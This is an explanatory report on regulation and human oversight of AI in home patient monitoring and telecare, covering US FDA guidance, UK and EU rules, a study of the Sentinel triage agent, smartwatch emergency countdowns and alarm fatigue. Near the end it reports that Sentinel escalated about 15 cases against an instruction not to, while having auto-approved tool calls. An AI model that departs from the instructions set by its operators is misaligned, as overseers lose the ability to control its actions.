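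The same criterion affects telecare. The FDA counts someone as a health care professional only if a state or another governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to provide care. Registered and licensed practical nurses qualify, but alarm operators without such a credential don't, however experienced they are. Software that recommends a medical response to these operators therefore can't use the exemption.

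If a product is a medical device, the FDA can regulate its manufacturer and take action after the product is on sale, as it has against Philips and iRhythm. The FDA generally leaves the practice of medicine to the states, so device status does not require the clinic that buys the product to assign a nurse to it or give the nurse enough time.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction. It lists the new guidance as final.

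One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

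Under the FDA's position, such software still fails Criterion 3, although Cooley writes that it can now count as "non-device". The FDA only chooses not to enforce the law against it, and could reverse that policy without Congress. The National Law Review points out that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In home monitoring, several will often be appropriate, since a nurse can respond to a patient's rising weight with a phone call, an extra visit or a request to change the diuretic.

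The other change concerns time pressure and automation bias, which the FDA moved from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Lawyers disagree about what this means:

- JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the FDA as "walking back" both factors, so that clinicians could use software in more ways without its becoming a device.
- Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions has stayed the same.
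- Cooley thinks the FDA now spreads its analysis of time pressure across Criteria 3 and 4.
- The National Law Review noticed that a statement about time-critical software remained under Criterion 3, perhaps by oversight.

Most of this is clear from the FDA's own text. The correction of 29 January deleted the leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The FDA now states under Criterion 4 that software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. In a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that the FDA had removed time pressure from Criterion 3 but still considers it under Criterion 4. Cooley's reading is understandable, though, because many of the FDA's examples still give a combined reason for failing "Criterion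 3 or 4".

An urgent alarm still counts as a device after time pressure moved from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, because failing either criterion is enough. Only the legal reason has changed. The move may also have kept urgent recommendations out of the FDA's new policy, which tolerates single recommendations from software that fails only Criterion 3. The cardiovascular risk tool, for example, loses the benefit of that policy if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and Faruq and Deoras give Criterion 4 as the reason.

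Covington notes that the FDA did not specify in 2022 how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical, and has not done so since. The 24-hour example suggests a threshold, but the FDA also calls the heart failure prediction time-critical without mentioning any period. A company that sells a seven-day risk score can't be sure whether the score counts as time-critical.

### The objection about the 2004 paper

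The FDA claims that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. It cites only one source for this claim, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that doctors make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work.

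This is a fair criticism of the FDA's citations. An agency that uses a psychological claim to decide which medical software it regulates should cite evidence from medicine, and such evidence exists. For example, a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from decision support systems made clinicians more likely to decide wrongly. The age of the Cummings paper is a weaker argument, because familiarity with smartphones could make people either more critical of automated advice or more used to accepting it.

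The FDA's conclusion also depends less on the paper than Cooley suggests, because Congress itself required that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation. If an alarm requires a response within two minutes and checking its basis takes ten, the clinician can't do the review, whether or not she has any bias. The fact that doctors often make fast decisions doesn't mean they can audit an algorithm at the same time. However, the paper gives the FDA no basis for setting a threshold that treats 24 hours as urgent and 72 hours as not.

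### What ACCESS and TEMPO require

ACCESS is a voluntary Medicare payment model that CMS started on 5 July 2026 and plans to continue until June 2036. It pays organisations to manage long-term conditions with technology, including remote monitoring. The qualifying conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, some stages of kidney disease, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety, but not heart failure.

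Each participant must appoint a physician as Medical Director, who is accountable for the quality of care. CMS requires the Medical Director to help develop and approve a written patient safety plan with protocols for escalating care and managing adverse events. The Medical Director must also monitor patients' outcomes and make sure that staff follow the plan. Participants must recognise when a patient needs more care than they can offer and refer the patient elsewhere. These duties amount to human oversight at the level of the programme, close to what the European ethics guidelines call a human in command. The care delivery requirements don't oblige a clinician to review each AI output, and they set no deadline for answering an alarm.

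CMS withholds half of the annual payment until a patient's 12 months are over. In the first year, a participant earns the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets, such as a 10-point drop in systolic blood pressure, and it also stays within a separate limit on duplicate services. This gives the participant a reason to monitor whether its software works overall, but less reason to pay for a nurse who catches rare emergencies, because one missed emergency hardly affects the share of patients who reach their targets.

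TEMPO, which the FDA (2025) announced in connection with the ACCESS model, relaxes requirements for some devices used in that model. The FDA expects to choose about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, according to JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model Expanding Technology-Supported Care Options*. These manufacturers may ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, such as the need for authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform. According to its *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, the FDA will work out with each manufacturer when this is appropriate. It began sending follow-up requests to potential participants in March 2026.

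ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* reports that the FDA will screen out devices with a potential for serious risk but has not defined the threshold in practice. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* allows participants to use devices that meet FDA requirements or for which the FDA has agreed not to enforce them. A Medical Director may therefore be accountable for patients whose monitoring software the FDA has not yet authorised. Before accepting such software, the director should ask the manufacturer what evidence it has and which alarms it has tested.

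### Accreditation and state law

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has long had a safety goal on clinical alarms. The goal required hospitals to identify their most important alarms, decide who may change the settings or switch an alarm off, determine how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and train those staff. The same steps make sense for a remote monitoring service, but the Joint Commission wrote the goal for hospitals, and an independent monitoring company may have no such accreditation. The Joint Commission reorganised its safety goals in January 2026, so a hospital running a hospital-at-home programme should check which alarm requirements its current manual contains.

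In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. It recommends governance structures, training and continued monitoring of AI tools, but hospitals do not have to follow it.

Some states require clinicians to be involved in particular uses of AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, only within the scope of their licence. They must review the records that AI creates and tell patients that they use it. The law would apply to a doctor whose software proposes a diagnosis from home ECGs, but it doesn't clearly cover an alarm that the software suppresses, because the doctor then has no record to review.

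Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave these out if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The rule could apply to an automated text that tells a patient her readings are stable, but it doesn't require anyone to check that they are.

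State licensing laws also determine whether a nurse may assess a patient or change a dose independently. For most other questions, such as how many patients one nurse can monitor, American services rely on their own protocols and contracts and the threat of malpractice claims. Medicare's billing rules add some conditions for payment.

### Medical device rules in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. In Northern Ireland the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies. Both sets of rules classify software by its manufacturer's intended purpose, so software that ranks telecare calls is usually not a device in Britain either.

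The British regulations have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11, so software that only informs a clinician's decision can fall into class I, the lowest. Software that directly monitors vital functions belongs in class IIa or IIb, under the same test as in the EU. The MHRA plans to place more software in higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark until 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law the certificate was issued under. The MHRA has proposed making this permanent.

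Like the EU's device rules, British device law requires alarms on patient monitors but has no counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act. Since June 2025, stricter rules on surveillance after sale have required manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform in use and to report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious ones. These deadlines apply to the manufacturer's report, not to how quickly someone must reach the patient. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules.

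In England, providers of regulated care have a separate duty to deploy enough qualified and competent staff and give them the training and supervision they need. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects these providers, could use this rule against a virtual ward where one nurse has more alarms than they can handle. The rule doesn't mention AI or set a staffing ratio, and some telecare services may not need to register with the Commission.

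### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Two NHS standards in England are more specific about software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use them. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they can still cover a dashboard that is not regulated as one.

Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration. The organisation must then identify how the software could harm patients, estimate the risks, decide on controls, and record all this in a hazard log. It must also explain in a clinical safety case report why the system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer does this for the product under DCB0129, and the hospital does it for its own patients, staff and procedures under DCB0160.

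The manufacturer's hazard log for the heart failure software might list the error of labelling a deteriorating patient "low risk", with a nurse's review as the control. Under DCB0160, the hospital has to ask whether that control will work on its own ward. If the nurse has one minute per patient and no access to the medication list, the hospital has to admit that the risk remains or add another control, such as a weekly check of patients with low scores. The hospital must also reconsider its safety case when the system changes, for example when an update alters how the score is calculated.

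DCB0160 therefore leads to the same questions as the four conditions for meaningful oversight, but it doesn't prescribe the answers. It requires the people who manage clinical risks to be competent, but it doesn't require training for the nurse who reads the dashboard unless the hospital chooses training as a control. It also sets no response time. A hospital could comply on paper with a hazard log that lists "clinician reviews output" as the control for every risk, and only someone who compared the log with what happens on a shift would notice the weakness. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so buyers' contracts should name the version in force.

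It is less clear how far DCB0160 applies to telecare. A council that buys alarms as part of social care may not see itself as a health organisation, and the alarm centre may hold only a voluntary certificate. The council can still ask for a hazard log and a named Clinical Safety Officer in its contract.

### UK law on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and they keep the EU's test for which decisions are significant. The new rules allow organisations to make many more significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell the people affected about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decisions and obtain human intervention.

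This relaxation largely excludes health data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, the organisation may fully automate it only with the person's explicit consent, or under narrow conditions that involve a law or a contract together with a substantial public interest. As under the EU rules, AI that closes an alarm by itself could well be making such a decision. Consent may be hard to obtain from some telecare users, such as people with advanced dementia.

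A service can avoid these restrictions by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. The 2025 Act requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and lets the government define in regulations what counts as meaningful. A nurse who accepts sixty labels in an hour without opening a chart would be a poor example of meaningful involvement. A British court may take account of the EU's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores but does not have to follow it.

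The duty to tell people about significant automated decisions adds little protection in home monitoring, because a notice that arrives after a missed emergency is of little use.

### The three systems compared

The EU entries describe the AI Act's future duties for high-risk systems, which legislators may yet lift for medical devices.

| | Who must be able to intervene | Who must train them | Is a response time set? |
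|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The people whom the hospital or alarm centre assigns to oversee the system | The hospital or alarm centre | Not in the AI Act; some national telemonitoring rules set deadlines |
| US | No general federal rule names anyone; ACCESS makes a physician accountable for care as a whole | No general federal rule for AI in home monitoring; accreditation and state rules vary | Not for remote monitoring in general; hospital at home needs emergency personnel in the home within 30 minutes |
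| UK | A person, on request, after a significant automated decision; in England, also anyone whom the hospital's own safety case relies on | In England, the registered care provider, under general staffing rules | Not in device law, DCB0129, DCB0160 or data protection law |

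## Deciding which steps the AI may take without a person

EU, US and British laws largely let each service decide which steps its AI may take alone. One product can combine several forms of oversight, so the service should list the product's functions separately, including background ones such as discarding faulty readings. It can then decide for each function whether the AI acts by itself, acts unless somebody stops it, or only proposes an action.

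### Four questions for each function

The service should first compare how soon someone must act with how long a reviewer needs, including the wait before anyone opens the case. A heart failure patient who has gained 1.6 kg in five days can wait until the afternoon for a nurse's call, but someone whose heart has stopped can't wait for a nurse to log in. If staff take four hours to open an alarm on a Sunday and the patient needs an answer within one, the service has to staff Sundays better or let the software act in the meantime, such as by phoning the nurse on call.

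The service should also estimate, at least roughly, how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If it considers one missed deterioration as bad as 50 unnecessary phone calls, and p is the probability that the patient is deteriorating, a call is worthwhile when 50 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. With a ratio of 5 to 1, the threshold would be about 17%. Every alarm threshold implies such a ratio, so a service that keeps the vendor's default settings has accepted one without discussing it.

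The next question is whether someone can undo the action. A needless request to step on the scale again takes two minutes of the patient's time. If the AI wrongly tells a patient that all is well, a nurse can correct the message but can't give back the hours the patient has already waited.

The last question is whether anyone would notice an error. An ambulance crew finds out on arrival that the AI's call was unnecessary, but if the AI hides an important alarm, the patient may go into hospital three days later without anyone connecting the two events. If the answers to the four questions conflict, this one should usually weigh most, because a service can't reverse or count mistakes it never finds.

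The table suggests starting points for typical functions. A service with sicker patients or fewer staff might answer differently.

| Function | Time a person has | Can someone undo it? | Who would notice an error? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a repeat reading | Hours | Yes | The patient | AI acts alone |
| Move a patient up the list | Hours | Yes | The nurse who opens the case | AI acts alone |
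| Tell a patient that all is well | Hours | Only in part | Perhaps nobody | A person approves |
| Close or hide an alarm | Minutes to days | Only if someone finds it | Probably nobody | A person decides, or regularly checks hidden alarms |
| Change a diuretic dose | Hours to days | Only in part | Staff, at the next blood test or admission | A person decides |
| Call an ambulance for someone who does not respond | Minutes | Usually | The call handler or the crew | AI acts after a countdown |

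### What the reviewer gets to see

Where human review comes in the process can matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Suppose 100 patients are deteriorating, the software flags 90 of them, and a nurse recognises 90% of the deteriorating patients she reviews. If she reviews only the flagged cases, she recognises 81 (0.9 × 0.9). Training could raise that to 90 at most, because she never sees the other ten.

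The nurse and the software miss far fewer deteriorating patients if both check everyone and either can raise the alarm. The software misses ten patients in 100 and the nurse catches nine of those, so together they find 99 (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). But this takes far more work. Suppose each also wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 stable readings. If the nurse sees only the readings the software flags, she reads 100 of these and acts needlessly on ten. If both check everything, she reads all 1,000 and together they raise 190 false alarms. A virtual ward with 30 patients may be able to handle this workload, but a programme with 3,000 probably can't.

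The 99% also assumes that the nurse's errors are independent of the software's. The general formula is 1 − (the share of cases the software misses × the share of those misses that the nurse also misses). If she overlooks half of the software's ten misses, together they find 95 of the 100 patients. If she overlooks all ten, they find 90, and her review adds nothing, even though she recognises 90% of deteriorating patients overall.

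In practice, the nurse and the software are likely to make some of the same errors. Both may rely on the same faulty scale or outdated medication list, and some patients are hard for anyone to judge. The nurse may also see the software's label before forming her own view. A service can make her errors more independent of the software's by giving her information it lacks, most simply by having her phone the patient.

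Reading a sample of the cases the software didn't flag is a common compromise, but it catches few of the patients the software missed. If the nurse reads a random tenth of the unflagged cases, detection rises from 81% to just under 82%. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much the software misses.

### The Sentinel study

Sentinel is an AI agent that sorts home readings by urgency. It was developed by AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors people with chronic illness. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested it on 500 readings from 340 of the company's patients. The readings came from blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. The patients' mean age was 70, and about a third had heart failure.

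The agent used a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 21 tools for retrieving and searching data. For each new reading, it looked up the patient's diagnoses, medications, hospital stays and earlier readings, and decided whether to check clinical notes or call records as well. It then chose one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. It made about 14 look-ups for readings it classed as emergencies and about nine for those it classed as harmless.

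Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated the same readings on the same scale, with three of the six rating each reading. Their majority vote served as the correct answer. Kim and colleagues left out 33 readings on which all three reviewers chose different levels, so the accuracy figures cover the other 467. Of these, 104 were "actionable", meaning emergency or urgent.

Sentinel recognised 23 of the 24 emergencies. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 99%. The study also tested two simpler methods, one with fixed limits and one that compared each reading with the patient's own previous 30 days.

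| | Actionable readings caught (of 104) | Other readings wrongly flagged (of 363) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 (88%) | 52 (14%) | 64% |
| Fixed limits | 102 (98%) | 148 (41%) | 41% |
| Patient's own baseline | 19 (18%) | 22 (6%) | 46% |

The baseline method did badly because when a patient's values were always abnormal, it treated them as normal for that patient. Krieger's proposal to compare patients with themselves is more elaborate, but a simple version of it could have the same problem.

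Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alarms than fixed limits but missed ten more actionable readings, a ratio of roughly ten fewer false alarms for each additional miss. A service that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the fixed limits on this measure. However, the fixed limits classified all 24 emergencies as merely urgent, which could delay the call until the next day. A service could keep the fixed limits and have Sentinel rank their alarms, although the study did not test this.

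Sentinel also got 23 emergencies right but called another 33 readings emergencies that the majority had rated lower. Each emergency rating would require someone to reach the patient within an hour. The burden elsewhere depends on the mix of patients. Of the 467 readings, 22% were actionable. If only 5% were, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 25% instead of 64%. A separate test of the agent's consistency suggests that such a mix is possible. In that test, the agent rated only about 10% of results as urgent or emergency, compared with 33% in the main test.

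### Did Sentinel beat the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues claim that the agent detected both emergencies and actionable readings better than every individual clinician. They compared each clinician's ratings with those of the other two clinicians who had rated the same readings, counting only readings on which those two agreed, and then tested the agent in the same way. The agent recognised 39 of 40 emergencies, while the clinicians together recognised 24 of 40.

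The 40 emergencies include only 24 different readings. Judging by the published counts, eight of these, on which all three reviewers agreed, appear three times each. Each clinician was tested on only five to nine emergencies, and one nurse practitioner, who recognised one of eight, lowered the combined result considerably. The other clinicians recognised 23 of 32, or 72%. The agent still did better, but how much better is very uncertain.

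The claim about actionable readings contradicts the study's own results. The nurse practitioner who did worst on emergencies caught 20 of 21 actionable readings, and the agent caught 19 of the same 21. She apparently noticed that these patients needed help but often rated them urgent when her colleagues chose emergency. She also rated a third of her readings too high.

The clinicians and the agent also worked under different conditions. The clinicians had unlimited time, but they judged isolated readings from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each. The agent searched the record itself and took a median of 94.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap. The study was retrospective, so nobody could phone patients to ask how they felt, as a nurse in a real service would.

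All six clinicians are co-authors affiliated with AnsibleHealth, and they also supplied the reference answers. The company funded the study, and its founder and chief executive is an author. The reviewers did not see each other's ratings or the agent's, which reduces the risk of bias. But the reference answers are not very reliable, since any two clinicians chose the same level only 60% of the time on average. If the highest level that any of the three reviewers chose is treated as correct instead, the agent's sensitivity for actionable readings falls to 80%.

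The agent may have been right in some of the disagreements. Most reviewers considered an 87-year-old woman's weight reading of 72.05 kg unimportant. The agent found that she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, and rated her case urgent. Two physicians re-examined the case, and one rated it urgent and the other an emergency.

Those physicians re-examined the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority. They settled on the agent's level or a higher one in 11 cases, and on a level between the agent's and the majority's in the other six. They could read the agent's reasoning, which may have persuaded them. Kim and colleagues report no similar check of the 38 readings that the agent rated below the majority, although those are the more dangerous errors.

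The study has further limits, most of which its authors list. It covers one organisation and one language model, doesn't compare results by sex, race or age, and treats several readings from the same patient as independent. It also didn't check whether the agent recommended the right follow-up or whether patients stayed healthier. In the consistency test, the agent rated each of 100 readings five times and gave 17 of them different levels on different runs.

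This evidence supports using Sentinel as an additional reader more than as a filter. As a filter, it would have hidden 12 of the 104 actionable readings. If a clinician saw only what Sentinel flagged, and caught actionable cases at the average rate of the clinicians in the study, together they would find about 63% of them (0.909 × 0.695). Sentinel's explanations would probably help her catch more, but she still couldn't catch the cases it hid. If Sentinel and the clinician both read everything and their errors were independent, they would find about 97%.

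### When only the wearer has time to intervene

In some emergencies, help has to set out before a clinician can review anything. Wearable fall detectors and some smartwatches therefore alert the wearer instead, by vibrating or sounding an alarm, and call for help unless the wearer cancels within a set time.

Falls usually leave more time than cardiac arrests, in which the chance of survival drops with every minute. *A Feasibility Study of the Use of Smartwatches in Wearable Fall Detection* cites findings that 47% of uninjured older people cannot get up after a fall, and that lying on the floor for more than an hour is linked with a 50% risk of death. An alarm centre can therefore speak to the person before it sends anyone.

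The FDA (2025) cleared a smartwatch function for this second emergency, Loss of Pulse Detection, which Google offers on its Pixel Watch. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe how it works:

1. The watch detects a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still.
2. A machine learning model estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped.
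3. Additional sensors check for a weak pulse.
4. The watch vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. Tapping a button or deliberately moving the arm cancels the alarm.
5. If the wearer doesn't react, a more noticeable prompt with sound follows.
6. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call the emergency services and reports a suspected loss of pulse, the location and the fact that a wearable detected it.

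During the countdown, the wearer is the overseer. This works well against false alarms when the wearer is awake, because they know better than any clinician that their heart hasn't stopped and can cancel the call. But the watch calls if it gets no response, and a wearer who doesn't need help may be asleep, hard of hearing or confused by dementia. The wearer also can't correct a missed emergency, because an unconscious person can't report it.

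If nobody cancels the automatic call during the countdown, the emergency call handler is the first trained person to judge the case. The handler can decide what help to send but may have to rely on an automated message alone. The manufacturer sets the detection threshold and the length of the countdown, and neither the handler nor the patient's clinic can change them.

The function often misses a loss of pulse. In the main validation study, with 135 participants, it detected 69.3% of pulseless events, according to Innolitics' *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), which reproduces the manufacturer's summary for the FDA. Researchers mostly develop such algorithms on simulated or deliberately induced arrests. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) describe a single case of a watch detecting a spontaneous arrest in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available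 smartwatch*, which they believe is the first detailed report of such a detection.

The function is also not intended for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease or cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). That excludes many of the heart failure patients in remote monitoring programmes. A clinic shouldn't relax its own arrangements because such a patient owns the watch.

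### How often the calls are false

In Google's own studies, the watch made one mistaken call in more than 21 person-years of wear. In one of these studies, wearers cancelled 15 of the 16 prompts, so the countdown prevented most of the mistaken calls. In a sample of real-world use, the watch made one call in 75 person-years, according to the summary for the FDA.

Calls are rare for any one wearer, but a million wearers would generate about 13,000 a year, or 37 a day. Shah and Sunshine estimate that researchers would need millions of person-years to record hundreds of real events. By that estimate, nearly all of the 13,000 calls would be false. Whether this is acceptable depends on how quickly call handlers can recognise a false call, which the published figures don't cover.

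A longer countdown lets wearers cancel more false alarms but delays help. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, gave volunteers a watch that raised alarms at random times and analysed responses from 25 of the volunteers. They estimate that wearers cancel 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20 seconds. With sound alone, they estimate that wearers cancel 89.4% within 10 seconds.

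Hup and colleagues applied these results to two other detection algorithms that would each produce more than 500 false alarms per user per year. A 20-second countdown would leave about two, which they still consider too many. They recommend a countdown of 10 to 20 seconds and criticise Google's 35 seconds as too long, because each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 6%. Somani and Rogers (2024), in *Just in time*, put the loss at nearly 18% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. A 35-second countdown therefore lowers the chance of survival by about 4% or 11%, depending on which figure applies.

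The experiment probably makes short countdowns look better than they would be in real use. The volunteers expected alarms, could earn a bonus for speed and took part only between noon and 10pm, and none was older than 64. An 80-year-old asleep at 3am might need much longer to respond. Hup and colleagues also suggest a longer countdown at night, which may be the fairest option once someone has tested it on older people.

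Apple's Crash Detection, which is meant for car accidents, calls emergency services unless the user cancels within 10 seconds, so a missed warning can lead to a false call. In December 2022 a 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic notifications from skiers' devices in one weekend (MacRumors, 2022), none of which involved an emergency (Digital Trends). The skiers had missed the vibration and sound under their clothing (Android Authority). One dispatch centre counted 185 false calls linked to Apple devices in a week, twice its usual number of calls of all kinds (Entrepreneur). Apple said software updates had reduced the rate of false calls.

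Evidence on fall detectors for older people is thinner. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a test in a Canadian care home, where the system detected the one real fall that occurred in 214 hours and raised ten false alarms. That would mean about one false alarm per wearer per day, but the study had only nine residents. People also trigger false alarms by accident. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports that 216 users of a Czech emergency service pressed the button themselves in 4,109 of 4,409 alarms, and that 55% of all alarms were accidental. A monitoring centre answered these alarms, so most never had to reach an ambulance service.

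### Should an agent act alone?

Supporters of autonomous agents argue that without them, readings would often be reviewed the next morning or not at all. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports their view that no human could follow so much data around the clock. Kim and colleagues estimate that Sentinel costs $0.34 per reading, or about $124,000 a year for 1,000 readings a day, excluding infrastructure and clinical oversight. By contrast, they consider the model used in the heart failure trial, in which doctors staffed a centre day and night, too expensive to expand. Human judgement is also inconsistent, and the six clinicians in the Sentinel study classed between 0.8% and 16% of their readings as emergencies.

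The argument from time is even stronger for cardiac arrest. Shah and Sunshine report that in the Seattle area 20% of people survive if someone witnesses the arrest, compared with 4% if nobody does. They suggest that one life could be saved for every six unwitnessed arrests that became witnessed. This is too optimistic for a watch, which can call for help but can't start chest compressions as a witness can. A STAT (2025) journalist doubted that an ambulance would arrive in time for someone who had collapsed alone at home. Sunshine replied that a partner in the next room might hear the alarm.

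Opponents of letting AI act without a person point to the information it lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the information a clinician has, such as how patients walk or answer questions. In an emergency department in Nevada, a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for a woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Another nurse, Adam Hart, noticed her dialysis catheter and refused because her failing kidneys couldn't have handled the fluid, and a doctor chose a different treatment. An AI agent with the power to order the fluids would have removed Hart's chance to object.

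A faulty update can also make the AI misjudge the same type of patient across the whole programme overnight, whereas a tired nurse may misjudge a few patients during a shift. The benefit of AI remains unproven for most uses. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI for wearable and portable ECG devices and found mainly retrospective studies, with little evidence that better detection improves patients' outcomes.

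Checking an AI's work can reduce the time it saves. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent that phones patients before a heart procedure saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, according to the unit's director, but a nurse at the hospital testified that nurses must still check its work. Similar questions arise for AI voice agents that answer telecare alarms.

The weight of these arguments depends on whether an action increases or reduces the attention a patient gets. If an agent wrongly raises a patient's urgency, a nurse sees the case and can correct it. If it wrongly lowers the urgency, closes an alarm or cancels a visit, the case may go unseen. A service can therefore reasonably let an agent request new readings, move patients up the list and phone the nurse on call, but leave reassurance, cancellations and changes of treatment to people. Escalation needs limits too, since the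 Colorado dispatchers' problems came entirely from escalations.

The service should enforce this division through the agent's technical permissions, because written instructions may not be enough. Sentinel had instructions not to escalate a case solely because nobody had contacted the patient recently. Yet in about 15 of the 105 readings that it rated above the majority, it escalated because a medically complex patient had gone weeks without clinical contact. The agent could also run general computer commands, and the software approved all its tool calls automatically. A monitoring service would be safer giving an agent read-only access to the record and a tool for alerting the nurse, but no tool that can close an alarm or change a prescription.

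## Setting an alarm load that staff can review

Staff need few enough alarms to read each one properly if they are to make the decisions that the AI may not make alone. Wearable sensors make this difficult. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports on 98 patients in Copenhagen who had just left hospital after an acute illness. The patients wore an ECG patch and a wrist oxygen sensor, and a cuff measured their blood pressure every hour. With simple limits and no filtering, the median patient would have set off 74 alarms a day. Fifty such patients would produce 3,700 a day, or one every 23 seconds.

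### How useless alarms change behaviour

People who receive many false alarms start responding to fewer alarms. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true. If 7% of a system's alarms were useful, a nurse who did the same would open about one in 14. This makes sense when she has other work, but it protects patients only if she can tell beforehand which alarms to open.

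Most of the clinical evidence comes from hospitals. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* (Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues, 2022) cites a systematic review in which 74% to 80% of hospital alarms needed no action and staff's response times were related to how many alarms they had experienced. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies, 48 of which looked at alarms. Thirty of the 48 found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and four were mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled deterioration. In others, staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had worn the nurses out.

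The 14 favourable studies consistently described someone managing the alarms, for example by adjusting limits or requiring an abnormal reading to persist before triggering an alarm. Some hospitals cut their alarms by more than 90% this way. Shaw and colleagues conclude that organisations that send clinicians too many worthless alarms are more at fault than clinicians who ignore alarms.

Their counts show how often researchers reported problems, but not how serious the problems were. Shaw and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies, nearly a third of which were pilots, and a pilot with a handful of nurses counts as much as a large trial. They also excluded home monitoring. Staff will probably react to unreliable alarms from the home in the same basic way, because the reaction depends on the person reading the alarm, not on where the patient is. But a false alarm from the home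 takes longer to check. A ward nurse can walk to the bed and see within seconds that a sensor has slipped, whereas a nurse at a remote dashboard has to phone, and if nobody answers she has a harder problem. Remote alarms also tend to appear silently in a list, so they may interrupt her less but are easier to leave unread.

It is less certain that removing alarms makes reviewers better at judging the rest. In *Silencing the Monitor That Cried Wolf*, an editorial on AI-filtered heart monitors, Reddy, Danford and Kutty (2025) point out that the study they discuss could not answer this question, and they call for a prospective test. False alarms can also harm patients. El-Medany and colleagues report that false smartwatch warnings of atrial fibrillation are associated with lower perceived physical well-being.

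Managers who want to detect alarm fatigue often know only the share of alarms that staff override, either by dismissing the alarm or by deciding against what it recommends. Xie, Liu and He (2026) warn in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* against treating this figure as a measure of fatigue. A nurse may override an alarm because it duplicates another, because she knows about an exception, or because she has made a justified clinical decision.

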